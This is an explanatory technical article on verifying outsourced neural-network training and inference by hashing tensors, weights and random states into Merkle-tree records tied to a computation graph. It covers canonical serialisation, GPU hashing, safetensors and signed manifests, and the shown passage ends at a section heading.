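# Binding tensors, weights and random seeds to a computation graph for replay

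## What does it mean to bind data to a computation graph?

A party that runs a neural network on its own machines can record the run in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The record lists the steps of the computation and, for each step, short fingerprints of the data that went in and came out. Binding means tying each piece of data (an input, a block of weights, the state of a random number generator) to its particular place among those steps, so that a later swap would be detectable. The party that ran the computation is the prover, and the party that checks the prover's claims about it is the verifier. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the basic case, in which the prover claims that f(x) = y and the verifier re-runs f on x to check whether the result is y.

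Customers of outsourced computing want this so they can check that they got what they paid for. A company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model (to train it further on the company's own data) usually sees only the finished product. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and gets one pass over 50,000. The resulting model can still pass rough checks. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that during inference, the running of a finished model, a provider can quietly serve a smaller or coarser model than the one the user chose. Auditors of training runs want to know whether a published model came from the published data and recipe.

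Governments that agree to limit AI development would also need a way to check each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows the prover to be a government, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running parts of a declared workload in a data center that both sides trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) would put the check next to the AI chip. Developers would declare the graph of operations, and a separate processor would recompute random portions of the results.

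### A small network

Neural networks compute on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a shape and a number format. An operator is one step of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication. The operators and the tensors that pass between them form the computation graph. The graph has no loops, so its operators always have an order in which each comes after the ones that supply its inputs.

A network with three operators is enough to show how binding works. It takes an input x and produces an output y, with intermediate tensors h1 and h2. Its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, are W1, W2 and W3. The middle operator also uses a random state r, which consists of the generator algorithm, key and counter that determine its random numbers.

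Let x = (1, 2), let W1 have rows (1, 0) and (1, 3), W2 have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and W3 be a column of two ones. The random step is dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen entries to zero and scales up the rest. In this example, dropout doubles the remaining entries, and r keeps the first entry and drops the second.

| Step | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = f(x, W1) | multiplies x by W1 | (3, 6) |
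| h2 = g(h1, W2, r) | multiplies h1 by W2, giving (6, 9), then applies dropout | (12, 0) |
| y = k(h2, W3) | multiplies h2 by W3 | 12 |

The prover has to bind each weight file to its place in the graph because a list of the files doesn't show where each one was used. With only a list, the prover could run the network with W1 and W2 exchanged. The first multiplication would then give (2, 3), the second would give (5, 9), dropout would leave (10, 0), and the output would be 10, which is wrong even though every file on the list is authentic.

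### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that anyone can compute from a string of bytes. SHA-256, a common choice, turns an input of any size into 32 bytes. Some different inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible inputs than 32-byte values, but nobody can feasibly find two that do. The parties can hash a tensor once they have agreed on its number format and byte order. Below, H(W1) stands for the hash of W1.

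A published hash can serve as a commitment, a value that fixes data in advance. If the prover publishes H(W1) before the run, it does not have to show W1 to anyone yet, but it cannot later produce a different W1 that matches the hash. The commitment constrains the prover only from the moment of publication, so it does little if the prover publishes after learning what the verifier will examine.

Committing to a million tensors one by one would mean publishing a million hashes. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. Take four items X0, X1, X2 and X3, and write ‖ for joining byte strings end to end. The prover first hashes each item together with its position, as *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, prescribes:

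- L0 = H(0 ‖ X0), L1 = H(1 ‖ X1), L2 = H(2 ‖ X2), L3 = H(3 ‖ X3)

These are the leaves. The prover then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

- A = H(L0 ‖ L1) and B = H(L2 ‖ L3)
- R = H(A ‖ B)

R is the root, and the prover publishes only that. (Practical designs also put different tags in front of leaves and inner values, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

Suppose the verifier asks for X2. The prover sends X2 with L3 and A, the two "sibling" hashes that the verifier cannot compute alone. The verifier computes L2 from X2, hashes L2 and L3 together to get B, then hashes A and B together to get a root, which should equal the published R. A prover who substituted another item for X2 would have to reach the same R from different bytes, which requires two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path. The prover cannot present X1 as X2 either,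 because each leaf includes the item's position.

The proof grows by one sibling hash each time the number of leaves doubles. With SHA-256, a tree with four leaves needs two siblings, or 64 bytes, and one with 2^20 leaves (about a million) needs 20 siblings, or 640 bytes. The full list of leaf hashes for the larger tree would be about 34 megabytes. These proof sizes exclude the item itself, which for a weight tensor is far larger than the proof.

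### A complete record and a check of it

For the small network the four items can be a header and one entry per operator:

| Item | Content | Hashes of inputs | Hash of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | header: hardware, software versions, number formats | none | none |
| X1 | operator f, a matrix multiplication | H(x), H(W1) | H(h1) |
| X2 | operator g, a matrix multiplication with dropout | H(h1), H(W2), H(r) | H(h2) |
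| X3 | operator k, a matrix multiplication | H(h2), H(W3) | H(y) |

The prover publishes the root R over these four items and keeps the items and the tensors. The format is close to that of *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for settling disputes between compute providers. In Verde, each operator's entry holds its connections to other operators, the operation and its settings, and the hashes of all input and output tensors. A Merkle tree covers all the entries.

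The header tells the verifier which setup to imitate, since rounding can differ between machines and software versions. For inference, Cankaya found that most of the relevant facts stay fixed while a model is serving, including the type of chip, the software and the way several chips split the work. The exception is the batch size (the number of requests the machine processes together), which adds one whole number to the record per pass through the network. Training requires more information, and the replay metadata in *OVIG* include random seeds, the order of the data and the learning rate schedule.

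Other designs record less. In the scheme of Yao and colleagues, the prover publishes a single hash over a Merkle root for the weights, a Merkle root for the graph, H(x), H(y), and a block of metadata. The prover supplies hashes of intermediate tensors, such as h1 and h2, only if somebody disputes the result. Undisputed runs therefore have very little overhead. But a verifier who later wants to check g alone has no hash of h1 from the time of the run, and must establish what h1 was before checking anything else.

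With the fuller record, a verifier who already holds R can check g like this:

1. The prover sends X2 with its two siblings, and the verifier recomputes the root. If it equals R, this is the entry that the prover committed to.
2. The prover sends h1, W2, r and h2. The verifier hashes each one and compares the results with the four hashes in X2.
3. The verifier runs g. It multiplies (3, 6) by W2 to get (6, 9), regenerates the dropout pattern from r, and arrives at (12, 0). This should be the h2 that the prover sent.
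4. The verifier opens X1 and X3 in the same way and compares hashes across entries. The output hash of f must equal the first input hash of g, and the output hash of g must equal the first input hash of k.

Without step 4, the prover could run three correct but unrelated operators. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial language-model services, makes this step unnecessary by storing each tensor's hash in a single leaf that the producing operator and every consuming operator share.

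Nothing so far shows that W2 is the weight tensor of the model the customer paid for. The prover made the record, and a dishonest prover can make a consistent record of the wrong model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) concedes that its own commitment to intermediate values does not by itself show that the expected model ran, because the adversary generates the commitment.

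The remedy is to compare the outermost hashes with values from somewhere else. Jin and colleagues require the provider to publish the hash of its base model before any contract exists, and the client, who supplies the training data, can hash it independently. In the small network, this means comparing H(x) with the customer's own hash of x, and H(W1), H(W2) and H(W3) with hashes that the model's owner published earlier. An outside rule must also fix the random state r, or the prover could try many values and keep the one it likes. Once these inputs are fixed, h1 is correct if f is computed correctly, h2 is correct if g is then computed correctly, and y is correct if k is too.

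### Intact data and correct computation

The four steps check both data integrity and computational correctness, which Jin and colleagues explicitly distinguish. Matching hashes establish data integrity by showing that the verifier holds the same tensors the prover recorded. Computational correctness is established when replaying the operator on the recorded inputs gives the recorded output.

A hash can bind a false output as firmly as a true one. Suppose the prover changes the output from 12 to 13 before writing its record, so that the record contains H(13) in place of H(y). When the prover later hands over 13, both the hash and the path to the root match, and a verifier who checks only these will accept the output. The verifier finds the fault only by running k and getting 12.

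The hashes are still necessary, because a replay can count as evidence about the recorded run only if the integrity of the data holds. If the verifier replays g on an h1 that the prover prepared specially for the replay, even a perfect match is not evidence about that run. The hash comparison can also fail when the prover computed everything correctly, for example if a disk error damages the stored h2.

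Many people run quantized models, which are compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits, and often a third party made the copy. That party can sign the hash of its file, which proves who published the file but not how it was made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest publisher can also validly sign a backdoored copy. To show that the copy derives from the original model, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare hashes.

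Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained a usable file recorded enough information to repeat the step under the study's protocol. This was partly unavoidable, because GGUF has no field for the build environment, and it is not evidence of cheating. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the researchers worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each tensor. With these details added, they reproduced seven of eight target files bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors.

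Whether the same kind of check can work for training was in doubt until recently. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) rightly argue that the hash of a trained model authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process behind it, which is the same gap again. Repeating the training can close this gap in principle. Cesarano and Monperrus say it cannot, because two runs of the same procedure end in different weights, but this is only true of training as most developers do it.

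In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 1.6 billion parameters with operators that give identical bits on different kinds of hardware, and released tools that let anyone replay a single training step and compare the result. The reproducible version ran at roughly a fifth of the speed of standard software. For every step they also hashed the data batches, weights, gradients (the computed corrections to the weights) and optimizer state (the running averages that training carries from step to step). The hashing took about six seconds a step, between 5% and 21% of the running time depending on the number of machines. Donaghy and colleagues attribute this extra time to auditing rather than reproducibility, because the run would repeat bit for bit without any hashes, but an auditor who replayed a step in the middle would have nothing to compare the result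 with.

A passed check covers only what the record lists. A prover who returned a stored answer without running the network would pass if the answer was correct. A correct y also doesn't rule out other work on the same machines. Cankaya, who considers rival states, lists hidden computation on extra, unreported batch entries as one of the threats. A faithful replay of training on poisoned data reproduces the poisoned model exactly, though an auditor who has the data can check it for poisoning.

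## How is a tensor turned into one agreed hash?

A hash function takes a string of bytes, and a program can turn the same matrix into bytes in more than one way. For example, row-major order lists the entries of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) as 1, 2, 3, 4, while column-major order lists them as 1, 3, 2, 4. The bytes below store each entry in float32, a format that uses four bytes per number, and are little-endian, so the least significant byte of each number comes first.

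| Order | Numbers | Bytes in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| Row-major | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 00 00 80 3f 00 00 00 40 00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40 |
| Column-major | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 00 00 80 3f 00 00 40 40 00 00 00 40 00 00 80 40 |

Both strings contain the same four numbers, but SHA-256 gives them unrelated hashes. If the prover hashes the first string and the verifier hashes the second, the check fails even though both copied the matrix correctly. They need a canonical form, a single byte sequence that everyone hashes for a given tensor.

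Byte order is the easiest part to settle. A big-endian machine stores the 32-bit float 1.0 as 3f 80 00 00, and a little-endian machine would read those bytes as about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴¹. Almost all current processors and GPUs are little-endian, so formats tend to use that order, and big-endian machines have to convert. OCaml's *package nx*, an array library, swaps the bytes on big-endian machines before it saves a tensor.

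### Shape and number format

The numbers 1 to 6 can fill a matrix with two rows and three columns, or one with three rows and two columns. In row-major order both matrices give the same 24 bytes, so hashing the data alone gives the same result for both. The same bytes can also represent different numbers in different formats. The bytes 00 00 80 3f are 1 in float32, 1,065,353,216 as a 32-bit integer, and the pair (0, 1) in the 16-bit format bfloat16. A prover who had committed only to raw bytes could later pick whichever shape and number format suited it.

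The hash must cover the shape and the number format, and the encoding must make clear where each field ends. If a program writes the shape as decimal digits with no separator, 1 × 11 and 11 × 1 both become "111". Both tensors have 11 entries, so they get the same hash if their entries and number format match. Fixed-length integers fix this, but without a count of dimensions it is still unclear where the shape stops and the data begins. With 64-bit integers throughout, a vector containing 0 and 5 is written as 2, 0, 5, which is the same sequence as an empty tensor of shape 2 × 0 × 5.

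Here is a layout that avoids these problems, filled in for the 2 × 2 matrix:

| Field | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 byte | a code for float32 |
| Number of dimensions | 8 bytes | 2 |
| Dimensions | 8 bytes each | 2, 2 |
| Data, row-major and little-endian | 16 bytes | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The whole string is 41 bytes long, and H(X) is its SHA-256 hash. The data need no length field, because the shape and format determine their length in bytes.

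CJC-Lang's *tensor_snap.rs*, a source file from a programming language designed for repeatable results, uses nearly this layout. It omits the format code because it handles only 64-bit floating-point numbers. It ends each file with a 64-bit checksum that would be unsafe as a commitment, as noted in its own comments. The checksum XORs each eight-byte number into a running state (XOR flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a one) and then scrambles the state. Someone who alters one number can compute how the state has changed and XOR that difference into the next number, which cancels the change. This weakness doesn't matter for detecting accidental corruption, but a prover could use it to prepare two tensors with the same checksum.

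### Strides, views and padding

PyTorch, the most common library for neural networks, keeps a tensor's numbers in a stretch of memory called a buffer. It also keeps a stride for each dimension, which is the number of places to move in the buffer to go one step along that dimension. For the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), stored in row-major order, the strides are (2, 1). PyTorch transposes the matrix by swapping the strides to (1, 2) without changing the buffer, which gives the rows (1, 3) and (2, 4). The matrix and its transpose are therefore different matrices with the same buffer, shape and number format.

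Yao and colleagues deal with this by including the stride in their canonical form. They sort a model's weights by name and use SHA-256 to hash each tensor's raw bytes, number format, shape and stride. The matrix and its transpose then get different hashes, as they should. But the original matrix can also be stored as 1, 3, 2, 4 with strides (1, 2), which gives it a second hash even though every entry is the same. Dimensions of length one make this worse because their stride has no effect, so a library can set it to any number.

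The alternative is to put each tensor into row-major order first, as the CJC-Lang code does by copying every tensor before writing it. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents a widely used file format for weights that excludes strides, so programs have to pack each tensor before saving it. Equal tensors then produce equal bytes regardless of their memory layout. Tensors that are not already in row-major order need an extra copy.

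Flattening first is the better default, because a verifier with a different library can compute the same hash from the values alone. The memory layout can still affect a replay, since a library may use a different multiplication routine for a transposed input, and that routine may add numbers in a different order and round differently. The strides are therefore worth recording, but they can go next to the hash in the operator's entry, so that a matrix stored in two layouts doesn't get two hashes.

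Strides also allow views, which are tensors that use part of another tensor's buffer. The first column of the 2 × 2 matrix consists of 1 and 3, with an unused 2 between them. A form that hashes "raw bytes" has to specify whether to include the 2. In an example from Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors*, PyTorch saves one row of a 100 × 100 matrix by writing the entire buffer, so the file is 41 kilobytes instead of the expected 400 bytes. If the hash also covered the entire buffer, a verifier would need 99 rows that the operator never read.

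The same rule applies to padding. Some programs leave unused bytes between rows or tensors so that each starts at a convenient address, and those bytes can contain whatever was in memory before. PyTorch's file format, for example, pads entries so that each begins at a multiple of 64 bytes. None of this padding belongs in the hash. The filler tokens that bring short texts in a batch up to the length of the longest one do belong in it, because the operator reads them as ordinary entries of the tensor.

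### Shared weights and split tensors

Language models often use one matrix twice, at the start to turn tokens (pieces of text) into vectors and at the end to turn vectors into scores for the next token. PyTorch keeps one buffer for it under two names. Safetensors cannot express this sharing. Its function for saving a model keeps the first name that covers the whole buffer and drops the others. It adds a note about each dropped name, but Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* warns that the notes are not enough to recover the full sharing structure.

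For inference, the verifier can load two copies of the shared matrix and get the same results. During training, however, both uses of the matrix contribute to its update. Suppose an entry starts at 1.0, and in one step the first use subtracts 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.3. A shared matrix ends up with 0.5, while two separate copies end up with 0.8 and 0.7. The starting hashes are the same in either case, so a record of training has to store the tensor once and list both places that use it.

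Conversely, one tensor may be stored in several pieces, because large models run on many GPUs and each may hold only part of a weight matrix. If two GPUs split the 2 × 2 matrix by columns, the first holds (1, 3) and the second holds (2, 4). Joining the pieces in GPU order gives 1, 3, 2, 4, the column-major string from the first table, which has the wrong hash.

The prover can reassemble the tensor before hashing it, or it can hash each piece where it is stored and record which rows and columns the piece covers. Hashing the pieces separately reduces communication between GPUs, but the hashes then depend on how the tensor was split, so a verifier with a different number of GPUs has to split it the same way to check them. For published weights, hashing the whole tensor makes more sense. Safetensors stores whole tensors and lets each GPU read only the portion it needs, so users don't need a separate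 copy of the weights for each way of dividing the work. In one of Hugging Face's examples, loading only the needed portions cut the time to load the language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

The saving function in Hugging Face's *Serialization* can split a model's weights across several files. This changes every file hash but not the tensor hashes.

### Packed low-bit weights

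A quantized model may store each weight as a four-bit integer, called a code, and pack two codes into each byte. The model multiplies each code by a scale to get an approximate weight. With a scale of 0.5, the codes 3 and 10 stand for the weights 1.5 and 5. The byte is a3 in hexadecimal if the first code goes into the lower half, and 3a if it goes into the upper half. Changing the scale to 0.25 leaves the byte the same but changes the weights to 0.75 and 2.5.

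So the hash has to cover the codes, the scales, any offsets and the packing rule, including which weights share a scale. If the number of weights is odd, the form must also fix the four leftover bits, preferably at zero. Safetensors is of limited help here. Its documentation calls formats smaller than a byte tricky, and the library returns an error if a program requests a piece that doesn't start on a byte boundary.

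The hash should cover what the operator reads. If an operator works directly on packed codes, a hash of the weights converted to float32 can miss differences that affect its result. For example, codes (2, 4) with scale 0.5 and codes (1, 2) with scale 1 both give the weights (1, 2), but the operator can round differently in the two cases.

### Should anyone normalise values before hashing?

Float32 has two zeros, positive (00 00 00 00) and negative (00 00 00 80), which compare as equal. Ordinary arithmetic can produce negative zero, for instance when a program multiplies 0 by −1.

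There is a reasonable case for replacing −0 with 0 before hashing, because two correct programs can disagree about the sign of a zero. For example, the floating-point standard has allowed either answer when a program takes the larger of 0 and −0, and many networks take the larger of each value and 0 after every layer. The prover and verifier could then get different hashes for numerically equal results.

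Normalising −0 to 0 before hashing gives both the same hash, which causes problems if a later operator treats them differently. Suppose a run produces h = (−0, 4) and the next operator computes 1/h, which is (−∞, 0.25). The prover normalises h before hashing, so the record contains the hash of (0, 4). If the prover also saved the normalised tensor, the verifier's replay gives (+∞, 0.25) and an honest prover fails the check. If the prover saved the original, the verifier normalises it to check the hash, then replays correctly from the original. But both versions match the hash, so a dishonest prover can choose between them after recording it. The results may also differ by more than the sign of an infinity, since an exponential in the next step would turn −∞ into 0 and leave +∞ unchanged.

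Few networks divide by an entry that is exactly zero, so this would rarely matter. Still, making normalisation a step of the computation keeps the benefit and avoids the risk. Adding positive zero to every entry turns −0 into 0 under the usual rounding rule and changes no other number. If the run includes this step and passes the result on, the recorded tensor is the one the next operator used. This requires one more pass through memory.

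NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of operations such as 0/0. Float32 has 16,777,214 bit patterns for it, and processors differ in which one they produce. For 0/0, an x86 processor gives ffc00000 and an ARM one gives 7fc00000. Most arithmetic treats all of these patterns alike, which makes normalising them safer than normalising zeros. But an operator that sorts numbers by their bits, or copies one number's sign to another, could still give different results for different patterns. CJC-Lang keeps NaN bits unchanged and relies on programs not to produce stray patterns. Safetensors does not check for NaN.

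The simplest consistent rule is to hash the bits that the operator used. The verifier also has to compare results as bytes. Under ordinary numerical equality, an exact copy can fail to match because NaN does not equal itself, and a tensor with different bits can match because −0 equals 0. Rounding every value before hashing, to handle replays that come out slightly different, is a more drastic kind of normalising and has further problems.

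### What safetensors fixes and what it leaves open

A safetensors file has three parts. It starts with an eight-byte number that gives the length of the header. The header follows, in the text format JSON, and lists each tensor's name, number format, shape, and start and end positions in the data. The rest of the file is the data. For the 2 × 2 matrix under the name W, the shortest header is

`{"W":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

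This is 57 bytes long, so the file has 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes.

The format settles most of the choices above. Data are little-endian and row-major, tensors have no strides, and the data section has no gaps. The header allows much more variation. A program may add spaces at the end of it, and seven spaces would turn the 81-byte file into an equally valid 88-byte file. The header may also include free-form notes. In 2025 a user reported on GitHub that the library wrote these notes in random order, so saving the same content twice could give two different files.

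The order of the tensors also varies between libraries. An older version of the Rust library, whose code is on docs.rs, sorts tensors by number format and then by name. The Elixir library, on the package site Hex, sorts by name alone. Given a 16-bit tensor "a" and a 32-bit tensor "b", the Rust code puts b first and the Elixir code puts a first.

PyTorch's own files have similar problems. In *DVC-hash and PyTorch files*, a thread on a data-versioning tool's forum, Patrick asked how to get stable hashes for these files, which seemed to contain timestamps or file paths that changed from run to run. The answer was that the tool couldn't help and he would have to make the files reproducible himself.

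Parties that want to agree on weights should therefore read the tensors out of the file and hash each one in canonical form. A hash of the file covers everything in it, including bytes that belong to no tensor. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors code, found that the library did not sufficiently check the header against the size of the data section, so an attacker could append arbitrary data. The format's documentation now requires the header to account for the whole data section. If a program failed to enforce this, appended bytes would change the file hash but not the tensor hashes.

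### Hashing a 140 GB model

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, and each step needs the result of the one before. Hashing this model therefore takes about 2.2 billion sequential steps, which extra processor cores don't speed up.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that checks models and datasets as they load onto a GPU. In the paper's tests, hashing the language model GPT2-XL, which occupied 8.6 GB, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the algorithm. At that rate, 140 GB would take about seven minutes. SHA-256 is often faster because many processors have special instructions for it, but the weights must also be copied from the GPU's memory to the CPU's.

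The time this takes is acceptable for a company that loads a model once a week. But training changes all the weights at every step, so a prover who hashed them each time would spend far longer on hashing than on training.

The remedy is to hash many parts of the tensor at once. AFTUNE, the system that Jin and colleagues built for auditing fine-tuning, does it like this for a tensor X with n entries:

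1. Flatten X into a single row of n numbers and cut it into m = ⌈n/C⌉ chunks of C numbers each, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The last chunk may be shorter.
2. Hash all the chunks in parallel on the GPU, with one thread per chunk. This gives h₀, h₁, …, hₘ₋₁.
3. Join the chunk hashes in order and hash the result on the CPU: H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁).

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights takes up about 34 MB. With C = 4,096, it has 4,096 chunks, whose hashes total 131,072 bytes. The data that must still be processed sequentially is therefore 256 times smaller than the matrix.

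The formula, as Jin and colleagues write it, covers only the flattened numbers, so a 2 × 3 and a 3 × 2 matrix with the same entries in the same order get the same hash. The shape and number format have to come from elsewhere. An easy fix is to put those fields in front of h₀ in the last step.

AFTUNE hashes only the tensors at the edges of chosen blocks of layers and training steps. Depending on block size, it added 11% to 28% to the time for fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-14B, and 26% to 71% for ViT-Large, a much smaller image model. These figures include storage and other work, but hashing typically accounted for most of the added time because training has to pause while the GPU computes the hashes. The percentage of added time falls as models grow, since the computation between two hashes grows faster than the tensors.

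AFTUNE's overhead also depends on the training method. The optimizer AdamW keeps two extra numbers for every weight, which also need hashing. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the overhead was 33% with AdamW and 21% with SGD, a simpler optimizer. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, it was 16%, mainly because the large frozen tensors need no new hashes. For inference with the two language models, the overhead was between 4% and 15%.

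### Hashing on the GPU

Gan and Ghodsi also do the hashing on the GPU, but they start from the way a model lies in memory. PyTorch puts each tensor in one continuous stretch, while the stretches for different tensors are scattered. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, gives each block to one thread, and combines the block hashes in a binary tree. It can cut the blocks in three ways:

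| Method | How it works | Extra memory for GPT2-XL | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | copies all tensors into one buffer and cuts that into blocks | 8,623 MB | one hash for the model |
| Per-layer | builds a separate tree for each tensor, then combines the roots | 54 MB | one hash per tensor and one for the model |
| In-place | looks up where each tensor lies and reads all of them in a single pass | 54 MB | one hash for the model |

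The in-place method was usually the fastest. It ran 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU baseline, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL under SHA-3. Gains under SHA-256 were smaller because the CPU has special instructions for it. The results are given as speed-ups, so throughput can only be roughly estimated. If the 26 seconds on the CPU were for SHA-3, a 269-fold speed-up would mean hashing GPT2-XL in about a tenth of a second, or close to 90 GB per second.

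The per-layer method is the slowest, especially for models with many small tensors. ResNet152, an image model with 932 tensors, took longer to hash than VGG19, which is 2.4 times as large but has only 38. A computation graph still needs this method because each operator's entry lists the hashes of its own tensors.

Hashing on different hardware causes no rounding problems, since hash functions use only integer operations. Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four types of NVIDIA GPU gave identical hashes.

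### Adding hashes instead of chaining them

Sentry's second variant, the lattice hash, replaces the tree with addition. It treats the hash of each block as a list of 16-bit numbers and adds the lists position by position, discarding any overflow. In a toy version, each hash has two numbers that wrap around at 16. If block A has the hash (3, 14) and block B has (5, 4), the total is (8, 2), because 14 + 4 = 18 wraps around to 2. When B changes and its new hash is (1, 9), the prover subtracts (5, 4) from the total and adds (1, 9) to get (4, 7), without hashing A again.

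The order of addition doesn't affect the total, so the GPU can add each hash as soon as it is ready. Rearranging the blocks of a weight tensor would therefore go unnoticed if Sentry didn't hash each block together with its position. For training data, ignoring order is useful because developers shuffle their data. Sentry keeps a running total for each data source as it processes the batches in any order. The final total shows whether the run used exactly the samples that the source signed, but not their order, which a replay of training also needs.

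The speed-up over a CPU version of the same hash was up to 500-fold. The tree is still safer for binding weights against a dishonest prover, because a sum is easier to forge than a chain of hashes. Someone who can make small changes to many blocks can search for a combination that adds up to the right total, and a large model has millions of blocks. A lattice hash therefore has to be much longer than an ordinary hash, and Sentry's 64 bytes look too short when the prover controls the weights.

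### Why the chunk size belongs to the canonical form

Parallel hashing adds choices that both sides must make the same way. In AFTUNE's scheme, the numbers 1 to 6 are split into (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6) when the chunk size C is 4, but into (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) when C is 3. The chunk hashes and the final hash then differ, even though the tensor is bit-for-bit identical. Joining the chunk hashes in a different order would also change the final hash.

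Jin and colleagues used chunks of 4,096 numbers for Qwen, 3,072 for Llama, and 2,048 and 1,024 for the two image models. A model's owner could easily publish a hash computed with one chunk size while a cloud provider uses another, and the comparison would then fail even if the provider is honest.

Sentry's methods differ in the same way. Suppose a model has one tensor of 12,288 bytes and another of 4,096. The coalesced method joins them and splits the result into two blocks of 8,192 bytes, the second of which contains the end of one tensor and all of the other. The in-place method splits each tensor separately, so it gets three blocks, of 8,192, 4,096 and 4,096 bytes, and a different hash for the same model.

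Short blocks also bring back the need for tags on leaves and inner values. Under the in-place method as Gan and Ghodsi describe it, with SHA-256, a 16,384-byte tensor has two 32-byte block hashes, and its root is the hash of those 64 bytes. A tensor whose contents are exactly those 64 bytes has the same root. Adding tags or including the shape in the hash prevents this.

The parties have to agree on the hash function, the chunk size (and whether it is measured in bytes or numbers), the rule for combining the chunk hashes, and the layout of the tensor itself. If they use BLAKE3, AFTUNE's default hash function, they don't have to choose a chunk size or combining rule, because BLAKE3 splits any input into 1,024-byte chunks and combines them in a fixed tree. A program can apply BLAKE3 to a whole tensor with any number of threads and always get the same hash.

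### Signed manifests

Model publishers have begun to sign hashes, mostly of files. In the format from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for software security, a manifest lists every file of a model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature sits in a separate file, so the model files don't change. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the signing project Sigstore, announced version 1.0 of a signing tool that Sigstore developed with OpenSSF and the companies NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. The signer receives a short-lived certificate tied to an identity, and a public log records the signature. The log helps a company notice if an insider releases a model in its name.

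A verifier has to check the manifest as a whole. In *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects* on GitHub, a developer warns that verifiers that only look up each file's hash in the list can miss a file that someone has renamed, deleted or swapped with another. This is the same problem as with W1 and W2, but for files.

File hashes also stop matching if someone splits the weights across files differently or saves them with a new header. Sentry can put a hash for every layer into the signed statement, which then grows from 558 bytes to between 12 and 294 kilobytes for the models Gan and Ghodsi measured. With an ordinary manifest, the verifier can check the signature and file hashes, open the files, and compute the canonical hash of each tensor. This only needs to be done once, because the canonical hashes remain valid for any later copy of the same weights.

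## How are the hashes attached to the graph?

A list of tensor hashes identifies the tensors but not where each one belongs in the graph, so W1 and W2 in the small network could be swapped unnoticed. Language models contain many such pairs. Each layer of a Llama model, for example, has two matrices of the same shape, "gate" and "up", that multiply the same input. If the two are swapped, the model runs without errors but gives different answers. Input order also matters within a single operator, since a − b and b − a have the same inputs but generally different results.

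TAO, a scheme by Yao and colleagues, deals with this by building two Merkle trees, one over the weights and one over the operators, which refer to the weights by name.

### The weight root and the graph root

In TAO, the model's owner builds a Merkle tree over the hashes of the weights, sorted alphabetically by weight name. The top of this tree is the weight root, r_w. For the small network, the leaves are H(W1), H(W2) and H(W3), so swapping the contents of W1 and W2 changes the root.

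In Yao and colleagues' formula, a leaf doesn't cover the weight's name, which only determines the leaf's position in the sorted list. A proof for W2 therefore has to show that its leaf is the second one, and the verifier needs the full list of names to know that the second leaf belongs to W2. The prover and verifier also have to sort the names the same way, because alphabetical order, unlike numerical order, puts "layer.10" before "layer.2". Hashing the name together with the tensor would be safer and add almost no overhead.

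For the second tree, the owner writes down a signature for each operator n:

σ(n) = canon(name, kind, target, arguments, keyword arguments)

The name is a unique label for the operator's result. The kind distinguishes inputs, function calls and outputs, and the target is the function to call. The arguments are settings and the names of the input tensors, so the connections between operators need no separate record. The hashes of the signatures are the leaves of a tree, and the top of the tree is the graph root, r_g.

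In PyTorch, the middle operator of the small network becomes two, a multiplication m and a dropout. In slightly simplified form, the signatures are:

| Name | Kind | Target | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | input | x | none |
| h1 | function call | matmul | x, W1 |
| m | function call | matmul | h1, W2 |
| h2 | function call | dropout | m, p = 0.5 |
| y | function call | matmul | h2, W3 |
| output | output | output | y |

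Nothing in this table depends on the numbers in x, so the owner can publish r_w and r_g once, before any customer sends a request. For each request, the prover then publishes

C = H(r_w ‖ r_g ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ metadata)

The metadata consist of the device type, the kernel versions, the number formats and the length of the period in which others may challenge the result. (The random state r is not on this list and needs a binding of its own.)

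For the small network, C ties the input (1, 2) and the output 12 to these weights and this graph. If the prover secretly swapped W1 and W2 and got 10, C would contain H(10) next to the roots of the correct model. Anyone who re-ran the committed graph would get 12 and could show that the claim was false.

Yao and colleagues tested graphs with 1,000 to 5,000 operators. A proof that one operator belongs to a graph of that size takes at most 416 bytes.

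### Checking a slice of the graph

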